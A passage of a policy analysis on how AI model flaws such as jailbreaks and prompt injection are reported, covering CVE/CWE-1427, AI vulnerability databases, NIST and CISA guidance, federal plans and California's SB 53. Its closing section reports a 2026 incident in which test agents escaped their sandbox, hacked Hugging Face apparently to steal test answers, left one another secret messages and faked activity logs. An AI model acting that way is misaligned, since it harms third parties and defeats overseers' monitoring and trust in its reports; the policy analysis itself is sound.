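The clearest AI addition is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which appeared in version 4.16 of the list. The entry uses parts of the material on prompt injection that two contributors submitted in 2023. CIRCL lists 29 vulnerabilities that refer to it, including the GitLab flaw. Cisco says the underlying problem is that AI systems generally do not separate the instructions that control them from the data they process. Cisco also describes a separate CWE working group that reviews proposed AI entries.

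The entry's title fits the CVE working group's view that most problems lie in applications. The software that assembles a prompt is responsible for "neutralizing" input, and it can also limit what the model may do afterwards. The entry therefore covers GitLab's mistake, but not a model that gives bad medical advice in answer to an honest question.

### Databases that accept model flaws

Three databases have wider limits. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts vulnerabilities and hazards, MITRE's ATLAS accepts incidents, and the AI Incident Database accepts all three. Despite its name, AVID can therefore take flaw B, a hazard with no attacker. The last two columns of the table show how the databases' stated limits apply to the two example flaws.

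| Database | What it accepts | Who can read the entries | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Exploitable security flaws in products | The public | Unlikely | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | The public | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS incident sharing | Incidents | A trusted group | After someone uses it in an attack | Possibly, after someone is harmed |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | The public | Yes | Yes |

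The AI Incident Database has the best-documented contents. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and editors review each one by hand and add labels. Piao and colleagues extracted all 1,130 of its incidents up to the end of December 2024. These include discrimination, misinformation, and economic and environmental harm, which usually fall outside CVE's definition. In 2025, the CVE catalogue added about that many records every nine days. The two counts measure different things, since one incident may involve thousands of victims, but the gap suggests that much more organised effort goes into software flaws.

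AVID focuses more on classification. Zafran describes it as a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development, so a researcher could record flaw A by the stage at which it arises. She would have to leave the working prompt out of the public entry, but she could cite the entry when writing to each developer.

By contrast, MITRE shares ATLAS's anonymised reports only with trusted organisations. A company that has been attacked may prefer this because it can warn others without embarrassing itself, but the patient in flaw B would not see the reports.

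CVE, AVID and the AI Incident Database do not require developers to respond to reports. AVID and the AI Incident Database also do not pass reports on, so a developer may not know that an entry about its model exists. Under the CVE rules, a CNA that is considering a flaw in somebody else's product should make a reasonable effort to notify the maker, and a software maker that finds a vulnerability in a component it uses must tell the component's maker if that maker is a CNA. But no CVE rule requires a company to warn competitors that their own products may have the same weakness. Measured against the proposals, CVE only partly provides for passing reports to affected companies, and it covers only security flaws. The AI Incident Database has the wider scope and open reporting channel that the proposals call for, but it does not send reports to the companies concerned.

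### Whether CVE should cover model behaviour

NVIDIA argues that CVE identifiers should generally apply to applications and frameworks rather than models. It sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups. The first describes faults in the software around a model, such as careless handling of user sessions, which NVIDIA attributes to that software. The second describes tampered weights or poisoned training data, which it would track through supply-chain security. The third describes statistical properties of models, such as bias, memorised training data or susceptibility to adversarial inputs, which it does not consider vulnerabilities under CVE's definition.

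When someone copies a model by querying it repeatedly, NVIDIA places the weakness in the service that allowed unlimited queries or returned too much detail, not in the model, which was working as usual. It compares such cases to SQL injection, an attack in which an application passes hostile input to its database. The application is at fault there rather than SQL, the language used to query the database.

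This is convincing for model copying and for the GitLab flaw, where the application could have limited what the model could reach. It is less convincing for memorised data. NVIDIA attributes those leaks partly to overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely. An application developer cannot undo the training, and she can filter the output only if she knows that the model leaks. Assigning the model an identifier would be a sensible way to tell her.

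The existing rules offer a better test than a general distinction between models and applications. When a flaw arises because one product uses another's functionality, the CNA must ask whether there is a secure way to use it. If there is, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers the problem. For prompt injection, the answer depends on whether developers can build a safe application around a model that does not reliably separate data from instructions. They can if the model has no access to anything sensitive, but many of the products they want to sell need that access.

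Piao and colleagues describe another view, based on outcomes, that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. CVE practice already follows this view for the GitLab and Amazon flaws. But the view is a poor argument for adding flaw B, where no security property fails.

Supporters of wider coverage argue that shared identifiers are useful in practice. Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems slows the path from discovery to fix. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people need a standard way to describe the severity of a class of problem that will never be fully solved. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks partly meets that need, but two developers could score the same jailbreak without realising that it was the same one. Even a shared identifier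 does not ensure that scanners will detect a flaw, as Expel found that scanning tools covered only 44% of the CVEs it associated with Claude.

Limited capacity is the strongest practical objection to recording AI model flaws in CVE. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 new CVEs for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 by the summer. Participants at a July meeting reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July 2026* (2026). The rules would give each affected developer its own record for each flaw, so ten jailbreaks that each worked on chatbots from eight developers would add 80 records, many of which would soon be out of date as the chatbots changed.

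A limited extension of CVE to AI model flaws seems reasonable. Serious jailbreaks of downloadable models would be good candidates, because those models have fixed versions and the people running them need to add their own safeguards. Flaw B belongs in a database that can store error rates and injury reports, and listing it in a catalogue of exploitable weaknesses would serve patients badly. Some members of Congress have proposed legislation on AI and vulnerability databases, but the CVE Program can also act on its own. Under its rules, it must consider new guidance if a consensus develops around a "Vulnerability-like" issue. The working group's survey found no such consensus in January 2025, and the 2026 revision moved further away from counting jailbreaks.

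## United States federal policy from the 2023 executive order to the 2025 AI Action Plan

The CVE catalogue does not cover most unwanted model behaviour, and companies can refuse to take reports about it. By the end of 2025, the federal government had neither required companies to accept such reports nor set up an office to receive them. It came closest in two drafts of voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the stronger draft five days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted the work.

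### Testing and reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the first group of companies made voluntary pledges to the White House. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to require information from AI developers.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines red-teaming broadly, as a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, including harmful outputs and unforeseen undesirable behaviour. This covers both flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and flaw B, the chatbot's dangerous medical advice. The definition says testers often work with the developer, so it also allows for testers who don't.

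The order's duties were much narrower. They applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to report their training plans, model-weight protections, and red-team test results to the government. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the results had to cover four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

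In early 2024, the 2023 executive order required developers of the models it covered to report red-team testing "that the company has conducted". If an outside researcher had told one of them that her jailbreak drew biological weapons instructions from its model, the company would not have had to report her result. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance was looser. It covered a model's performance in red-team tests based on the guidance, whoever ran them, so a cautious lawyer might have advised the company to report an outsider's result if her method followed the guidance. But the company only had to report to the government. It did not have to answer the researcher, protect her account or warn other developers, and flaw B was not among the four subjects the order listed.

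### NIST's two drafts on misuse

The order also gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming. One result was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft from NIST's US AI Safety Institute. It covers deliberate misuse that harms public safety, from weapons development to sexual images of children. It excludes bias, discrimination, hallucination and accidental harm, and refers readers to other NIST guidance for several of those risks. Flaw B was therefore outside the draft's scope.

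For misuse, though, NIST's draft contained most of the safe harbor that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed that March. It recommended that developers publish a disclosure policy for "model safety issues" and promise not to sue outside safety researchers who act in good faith and follow the policy, or restrict their accounts. It also suggested that developers pay bounties and consider giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

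The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025, opened the flaw-reporting process to more people and more kinds of report.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the disclosure policy covers | "Model safety issues", with no definition | "Model flaws", with a definition |
| Whose concerns the company should review promptly | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors and the public |
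| Good-faith outside researchers | No lawsuits or account restrictions | No lawsuits or account restrictions |
| Bounties | For vulnerabilities | For model flaws |
| Where verified reports of misuse go | To third parties such as incident databases | To third parties such as incident databases and other developers |

The definition is probably the most important change. NIST defined model flaws as issues "that could lead to misuse risk", including security vulnerabilities, other safety issues and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in those safeguards, so flaw A belongs in a disclosure policy that follows the draft. Elsewhere, the draft distinguishes between gaining access to a system without permission and misusing legitimate access, and gives jailbreaking as an example of misuse. OpenAI and Google used a similar distinction to exclude jailbreaks from their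 security bounties, but NIST still recommended a bounty.

The definition is still narrower than the researchers' version. It requires that someone be able to misuse the model, so it excludes cases where patients ask honest questions and receive dangerous answers.

NIST's January draft also recommends that developers testing safeguards before a release consider what information about bypassing those safeguards might become public, whether they would learn of a flaw before the public did, and how quickly they could fix it. This advice suits jailbreaks because anyone can copy a published prompt.

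The draft's appendix on cyber misuse briefly addresses the hardest objection to a safe harbor for researchers' accounts, that a company cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker. NIST notes that writing software, drafting emails and probing systems can look the same in both cases, and suggests that reporting mechanisms may provide some of the missing context. That seems right, but only if the team that closes accounts can see the reports. A company can more easily recognise a researcher who has already written to it about her jailbreak than one it knows only through her prompts.

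### Where the drafts fall short of the proposals

The January 2025 draft adopts two of the five elements that researchers proposed, an open reporting channel and protection for good-faith researchers. It adopts a weaker version of the third, on scope, and does less on the other two, a common report form and passing reports to other affected companies.

NIST recommends a commonly used, standardized format, but only for verified reports of misuse. It gives the example of the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects reports of past events. A researcher who finds a flaw before anyone misuses it would still have to fill in each company's own form.

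The routing advice also covers incidents but not flaws. NIST added other model developers to the list of possible recipients, which is close to what the researchers wanted. But nobody has yet used flaw A to cause harm, so a developer could follow the practice exactly, fix its own model and leave its competitors exposed. The heading of this practice in the July 2024 draft included "incidents and hazards", and flaw A is a hazard. However, the detailed recommendations under that heading covered only misuse, and NIST removed the word "hazards" in January.

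NIST's revision made it easier for outsiders to send information to companies, but it weakened a passage on what companies should share with outsiders. The July draft recommended that companies regularly share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could publish any shortcomings. The January draft recommended sharing such information "as appropriate", to advance the science of AI safety.

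### Did the researchers influence NIST?

Evidence of influence is stronger here than for most matches between the proposals and later policies. Both drafts cite the safe harbor paper in a note to their safe harbor passage. In January, NIST added a note citing *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, to the passage on disclosure policies and began using the word "flaws" there.

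A citation shows only that the staff knew the paper, but the safe harbor wording follows the proposal closely, including the promise about accounts. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, reports that NIST revised the draft after hearing from more than 70 experts, so the origin of the other changes is harder to trace.

### What happened to the drafts

NIST released the second draft on January 15, 2025. On January 20, Trump signed an order revoking Executive Order 14110, according to a legal note reproduced by CustomsMobile. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of the month, told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to write an action plan for AI.

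The revocation removed the order behind the companies' reporting duty, but it did not automatically cancel the NIST draft, which also relied on a 2020 law, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST (2025) kept the comment period open until March 15. There is no sign of a final version. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, listed the closed consultation as the latest step, and a March 2026 update to Werner's article still describes the document as a draft.

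At the end of 2025, the closest federal match to the researchers' proposals was an unfinished NIST document, which would have been voluntary even in final form. A final version might still have been useful, because a researcher whose account a company had closed could have pointed to a federal standard that the company was not meeting. Companies also often cite NIST guidance when they describe their own practices, so a final text would have given them a reason to compare their safe harbors with it.

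### CISA's playbook for sharing AI security information

On January 14, 2025, the same week as NIST's second draft, CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. CISA wrote it with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other government agencies. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily report security incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems to CISA, and includes checklists of the details to provide. CISA can then alert other agencies, companies and foreign governments. Senders can label their information under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose colour codes limit who may see it.

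The legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from lawsuits over sharing certain security information and exempts that information from public records requests. The protection applies to sharing, so unlike the safe harbor that researchers asked for, it would not help someone whom a developer accuses of breaking its terms of use while testing a model.

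The act also raises the same problem for jailbreaks as the CVE rules. It protects information about ways of defeating a "security control", which it defines as a measure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon does not obviously protect any of those. Flaw A might therefore reach CISA through the playbook without clear legal protection, and the playbook does not cover flaw B. The playbook does give the government a way to pass a report to several companies, which the NIST drafts lacked. It was written mainly for security teams that already work with CISA, and a patient or an academic without that connection would be better off using CERT/CC's public form.

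### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It mostly recommends actions for federal agencies, including several that concern information about AI weaknesses.

The 2025 AI Action Plan's best-known measure in this area is a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Similar centers already exist in industries such as banking and energy, where members warn each other about cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI center with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The center would circulate information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals.

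The AI-ISAC proposed in the 2025 AI Action Plan resembles the coordination center that researchers had proposed four months earlier, but it would serve organisations defending themselves against attacks, not people reporting flaws. A power company might learn from it that criminals were attacking a particular AI product, but the plan does not describe how outsiders would submit reports or what a model's developer would have to do with them.

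The AI Action Plan also recommends that agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector through existing channels for cyber vulnerabilities. If the finder of flaw A reported it to CISA and CISA treated it as a vulnerability, the developers might eventually hear about it this way. But officials would decide whether to pass it on, and the existing channels have trouble classifying jailbreaks.

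The passages on incident response are slightly broader because they consider that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services, which could happen without an attacker. The recommendations, however, are about cybersecurity teams. The Commerce Department's center would work with industry to include AI in the standards and tools that response teams use. CISA would revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyber incident so that their security chiefs also consult their AI chiefs. Defence, homeland security and intelligence officials would encourage responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities.

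These passages are almost entirely about security. They could cover Flaw B if a hospital's AI system failed badly enough to disrupt care, but none would apply to a chatbot that, without any obvious failure, tells thousands of people to take the wrong dose.

The plan comes closest to outside testing in a different passage, which recommends a hackathon. Several agencies and universities would invite academics to test AI systems for security vulnerabilities, transparency, effectiveness and "use control", which presumably means keeping a system to its permitted uses. A jailbreak would fit that last category. Such events can be productive, as the DEF CON trial was, but someone who finds a flaw after the event would still have to choose among the companies' reporting forms.

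### Does the plan require incident reporting?

The Action Plan does not require any company to report AI incidents or flaws, although Longpre and colleagues describe it, along with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as one of the frameworks "beginning to mandate incident reporting". That description is accurate for Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The plan's recommendations are for agencies, and on vulnerability information it uses the word "encourage". Even the revised playbooks would only govern how the government responds to incidents in its own systems.

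The mistake only slightly weakens the FLARE-AI paper's main argument, because organisations that share reports voluntarily also benefit from a common format. They arguably need it more, since a company that doesn't have to share is more likely to give up when sharing is inconvenient. But the mistake matters for judging how far the proposals had been taken up, because at the end of 2025 no federal text discussed here required a developer to accept a flaw report from an outsider or to tell the government that it had received one.

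### Bills on vulnerability databases

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have expanded federal tracking of AI vulnerabilities, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in May by Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have required NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records. It would also have required CISA to update the CVE program or develop a new process for voluntary reports of AI vulnerabilities, and it would have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents. A House bill from September, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to its database.

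The Senate bill was the more useful of the two for flaw B, since an injury to a patient who followed bad advice would have counted as a safety incident. The record would have described her injury rather than the chatbot's general error rate, so somebody would have had to add up the individual cases. For flaw A, the result would have depended on whether officials counted jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. A law that required the CVE Program to update its catalogue without settling that point would have left it to specialists who already disagreed.

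More recently, Representatives Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson reintroduced a more modest House bill that would give CISA a year to set up an AI task force, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The task force would review existing AI security work, look for gaps in staffing, advise organisations on risks and brief two congressional committees twice a year. It could recommend a reporting channel for AI flaws, but the bill as MeriTalk describes it would not create one or change any vulnerability database.

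### The sharing center and Gold Eagle in 2026

An organisation called the AI-ISAC exists, but it does not appear to be the center in the Action Plan. The plan called for a center led by DHS, while AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) presents this one as belonging to the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a group of information-sharing organisations. The announcement says the center opened in October 2025 at the association's headquarters, and promises that it will bring government, industry and researchers together and run a round-the-clock response service. It is unclear whether DHS had started its own center by late 2026.

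The government opened something similar in July 2026, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover. It grew out of an order that Trump signed in June, not out of the Action Plan. Advanced models had become so good at finding bugs that several organisations could easily find the same weakness in the same software and each spend time on it. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), officials want to prevent this duplication, confirm that the vulnerabilities are real, and have a team of industry and government engineers rank and fix them.

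The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run the clearinghouse, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle reports the flaws to software makers through VINCE, though CISA plans to move to its own platform in September.

Gold Eagle therefore does much of what the researchers wanted from a coordination center. It receives reports, checks them, merges duplicates and sends them to the people who can fix the problem. However, it handles flaws that AI finds in software, while the proposals were about flaws in AI. A bug that a model found in the code of an AI coding assistant might qualify, as it would for a CVE identifier. Flaw A would not, because the fault is in the model's behaviour and there is no software vendor to ask for a patch.

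Outsiders do not seem to have a way to participate either. Officials have described the participants as AI companies, cybersecurity firms and operators of essential services. The White House would not name them, and accounts of the open-source members differ. Gold quotes a description of them as open-source software partners, while Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they include developers of open-source AI models. If model developers are members, they would at least have an established place to exchange warnings, and the government could widen the clearinghouse to cover jailbreaks without building a new one. Including jailbreaks that unlock hacking skills would be sensible, since those directly increase the number of attacks that members have to deal with.

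Under a second part of the June order, AI companies would submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Gold reported in mid-July that the framework was due in early August and that the government had not yet published it. A review before release could catch some jailbreaks that outsiders would otherwise find, but it cannot replace their reports, because 30 days of testing by one group of specialists will miss problems that millions of users run into.

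The government can act on an outside report without any of these provisions, as it did when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a report from Amazon. That response was much stronger than any the federal texts on reporting provided for, but it is a poor model for handling flaws in general. The government's only visible options seemed to be ignoring the problem or restricting the whole product. An independent researcher with the same finding would have had less chance of being heard than Amazon, and would probably have been wary of setting off such a reaction.

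On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its provisions cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a channel for reports from the public. The auditor works with the company's agreement, so the accord does little for researchers who have neither a contract nor an invitation. It could help them indirectly if auditors checked how companies handle the reports they receive.

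## Incident reporting laws in California and New York

California went further than the federal government in September 2025 by passing Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires some AI developers to report safety incidents to the state. The law followed a report by experts who had endorsed most of the flaw-reporting researchers' proposals. Legislators adopted the experts' advice on incidents but not their advice on outside researchers.

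### What California's working group recommended

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required the developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and undergo outside audits. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on June 17. The report did not argue for any particular bill.

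Their section on outside testing repeats much of the case for flaw reporting and supports a safe harbor for outside researchers. They argue that outsiders can test at a scale no company's staff or contractors can match, bring more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer. They also call for "routing mechanisms" to pass findings to other developers and to companies elsewhere in the supply chain. For example, if an image model readily produces sexual images of children, the suppliers of its training data should check that data for real abuse images, and the makers of apps built on the model should check their own products.

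Ruth Appel of Stanford belonged to the report's writing and editing group and was also an author of the March 2025 flaw-reporting paper. This does not prove that she wrote these passages, but the link is easier to trace here than for most of the policies that resemble the proposals.

A separate chapter covers adverse-event reporting, in which people report harm after a product is in use, as they do for vaccines and aircraft. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report such harm and allowing users to do so. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. Agencies could then widen the list as they learned. The chapter also suggests letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers that could benefit.

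One of its suggestions is that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did enough testing before release and published a summary. This seems unwise, because dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is the sort of problem that patients find after testers have missed it. The exemption would therefore remove reports where they are most useful. SB 53 does not include this exemption.

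### What counts as an incident under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm
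- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last item does not apply if the model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

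Earlier versions of SB 53 were broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes, amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm. Other amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says these changes responded to the bill's opponents.

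### Who must report, and how quickly

Every "frontier developer" must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For models below the threshold, the law only encourages reporting.

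Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents under the law, although CalMatters (2025) reported that it only targets companies with $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold applies to the law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and to its civil penalties, so smaller developers have less reason to comply. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could conceal an incident without facing a civil penalty under this law. Large developers face up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

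### The public channel and what the state does with reports

Members of the public can report incidents through the same state channel as developers. The committee's analysis describes this arrangement as implementing the working group's recommendation, and quotes the passage on combining mandatory and voluntary reports. This is the best-documented case of an idea from these researchers becoming law.

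The law requires the channel to collect the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. An outsider can supply the date and description but may struggle to show that the event fits one of the four legal categories of critical safety incident, and will rarely know what a company was doing internally.

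The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from Cal OES, California's emergency services office, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. It has no duty to reply to the person who sent one.

Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law does not provide for telling other developers, although the working group had suggested sharing anonymized findings with them. An outside report of an incident involving one company's model could therefore reach the federal government without reaching other companies whose models have the same weakness.

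Incident reports, including those from members of the public, are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized totals. The secrecy is reasonable because a report on a weapons-related incident could help another attacker. But the totals will not show which company had an incident, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer product. The law does not require outsiders who file reports to keep quiet, so, unlike participants in a private jailbreak bounty, they can publish their findings the next day.

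| Element | Working group's report, June 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard report | Diluted: standardized reporting, for harmful events | Diluted: four required items, for incidents only |
| Scope beyond security | Adopted for outside testing; a narrow start for event reports | Diluted: some harms with no attacker count, but only the gravest |
| Open channel | Adopted: users may report | Diluted: anyone may report an incident, but review is optional |
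| Protection for good-faith researchers | Adopted: a safe harbor | Absent |
| Routing | Adopted: findings reach all affected parties | Absent: officials may forward reports, but only within government |

### How the two example flaws fare

Flaw A, the jailbreak that works on several companies' models, is not a critical safety incident when a researcher finds it. Nobody has been hurt, and the item on deception does not apply because it covers a model deceiving its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user tricks the model. If a criminal then used the jailbreak to get instructions for a nerve agent and injured 30 people, the case would still fall below the threshold. With 60 serious injuries it would qualify, and the developer whose model gave the instructions would have 15 days to report it. Developers whose models had the same weakness but were not used in the attack would have nothing to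 report.

One detail of the definition of catastrophic risk does suit flaw A. Information that a model provides does not count towards the risk if people can find much the same information from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors' models give the same dangerous answer. Anthropic made a similar comparison in 2026 when it argued that the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was minor, though its argument concerned severity and not this law.

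Flaw B meets none of the requirements. If bad dosage advice seriously injured 200 patients over a year, they would count as 200 separate events, each far below the threshold. Even if 60 patients were hurt at once, the chatbot would not have helped with a weapon, evaded control or committed one of the listed crimes. A person who gave the same advice by mistake might be negligent, but would not be guilty of assault.

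The committee lists reliability problems, including invented content, among the AI risks that have already had real-world effects, and describes loss of control and large-scale malicious harm as less established. SB 53 addresses the second group, which looks odd given this analysis. One defence is the working group's advice to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of older technologies, such as search engines, along with its warning about too many reports. An emergency office would also be a poor judge of drug doses. These are good reasons to send flaw B to a health regulator, but the law provides no way to do so.

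CalMatters reports that critics also object to the definition because it leaves out disinformation and discrimination. These harms are usually spread over many people and months, so a law built around single disasters will tend to miss them.

### Three clauses that might help an outsider

Other parts of SB 53 could help the finder of a flaw, though none was written for her.

Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a short report that includes a way for "a natural person" to communicate with the company. This is probably the closest US law comes to requiring AI developers to have a public contact point, and a patient could use it to complain about dosage advice. But the law does not require anyone to read the messages, and a general customer service address, which most of these companies already had, would seem to satisfy it.

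The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company claims that its safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons, and a researcher emails it a jailbreak that defeats them every time. If the company then repeated the claim, the email would be evidence that it knew the claim was false. The company could still argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the law allows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested in 2026 that fear of this kind of evidence already makes companies reluctant to answer reports, so the clause may discourage replies to researchers as well as false claims.

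Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. A framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the company decides what to write. If a company included a safe harbor for outside researchers, the state could arguably enforce that promise, unlike the pledges companies made to the White House. This gives cautious companies a reason to leave it out.

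### Protection for employees but not for researchers

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish "covered employees" for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The danger does not have to involve an illegal act. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that most whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, so they would not cover a report that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy.

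Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Courts can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees.

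The whistleblower protections cover only the small group of employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. The working group had left open whether to cover them, because wider coverage would mean extra reporting channels and legal work for developers.

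Outside researchers get none of these protections. The finder of flaw A can still lose her account for testing a model, and the ban on silencing contracts does not cover the confidentiality agreement she would sign to join a biological jailbreak program. An employee who reports anonymously to a large developer is entitled to monthly updates, whereas Barton-Cooper says he received only an automated message after sending xAI a jailbreak for chemical weapons.

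The working group had recommended protecting both employees and outside researchers. Its summary lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. The findings at the start of SB 53 repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. There is a case for treating the two groups differently, because an employee risks her livelihood and may know things that nobody outside can discover, while most researchers can at least publish what they find.

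### The first year of California's channel

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, apparently to steal the answers to the hacking test.

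At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The simple explanation for the result is that nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes the result to an exclusion for the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to draw out deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to draw out hacking.

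The deception item is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. Whether it also demonstrated a "materially increased" risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes is a matter of judgment. The office may have had good grounds for its answer, but Snow gave none in the published remark.

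The case also shows why an open reporting channel helps little when outsiders lack information. As a member of the public, Hugging Face could have reported the break-in to the state. It detected the attack and disclosed it on July 16, several days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Until then, Hugging Face could not have named the developer or the model, or said that the attack came from internal testing.

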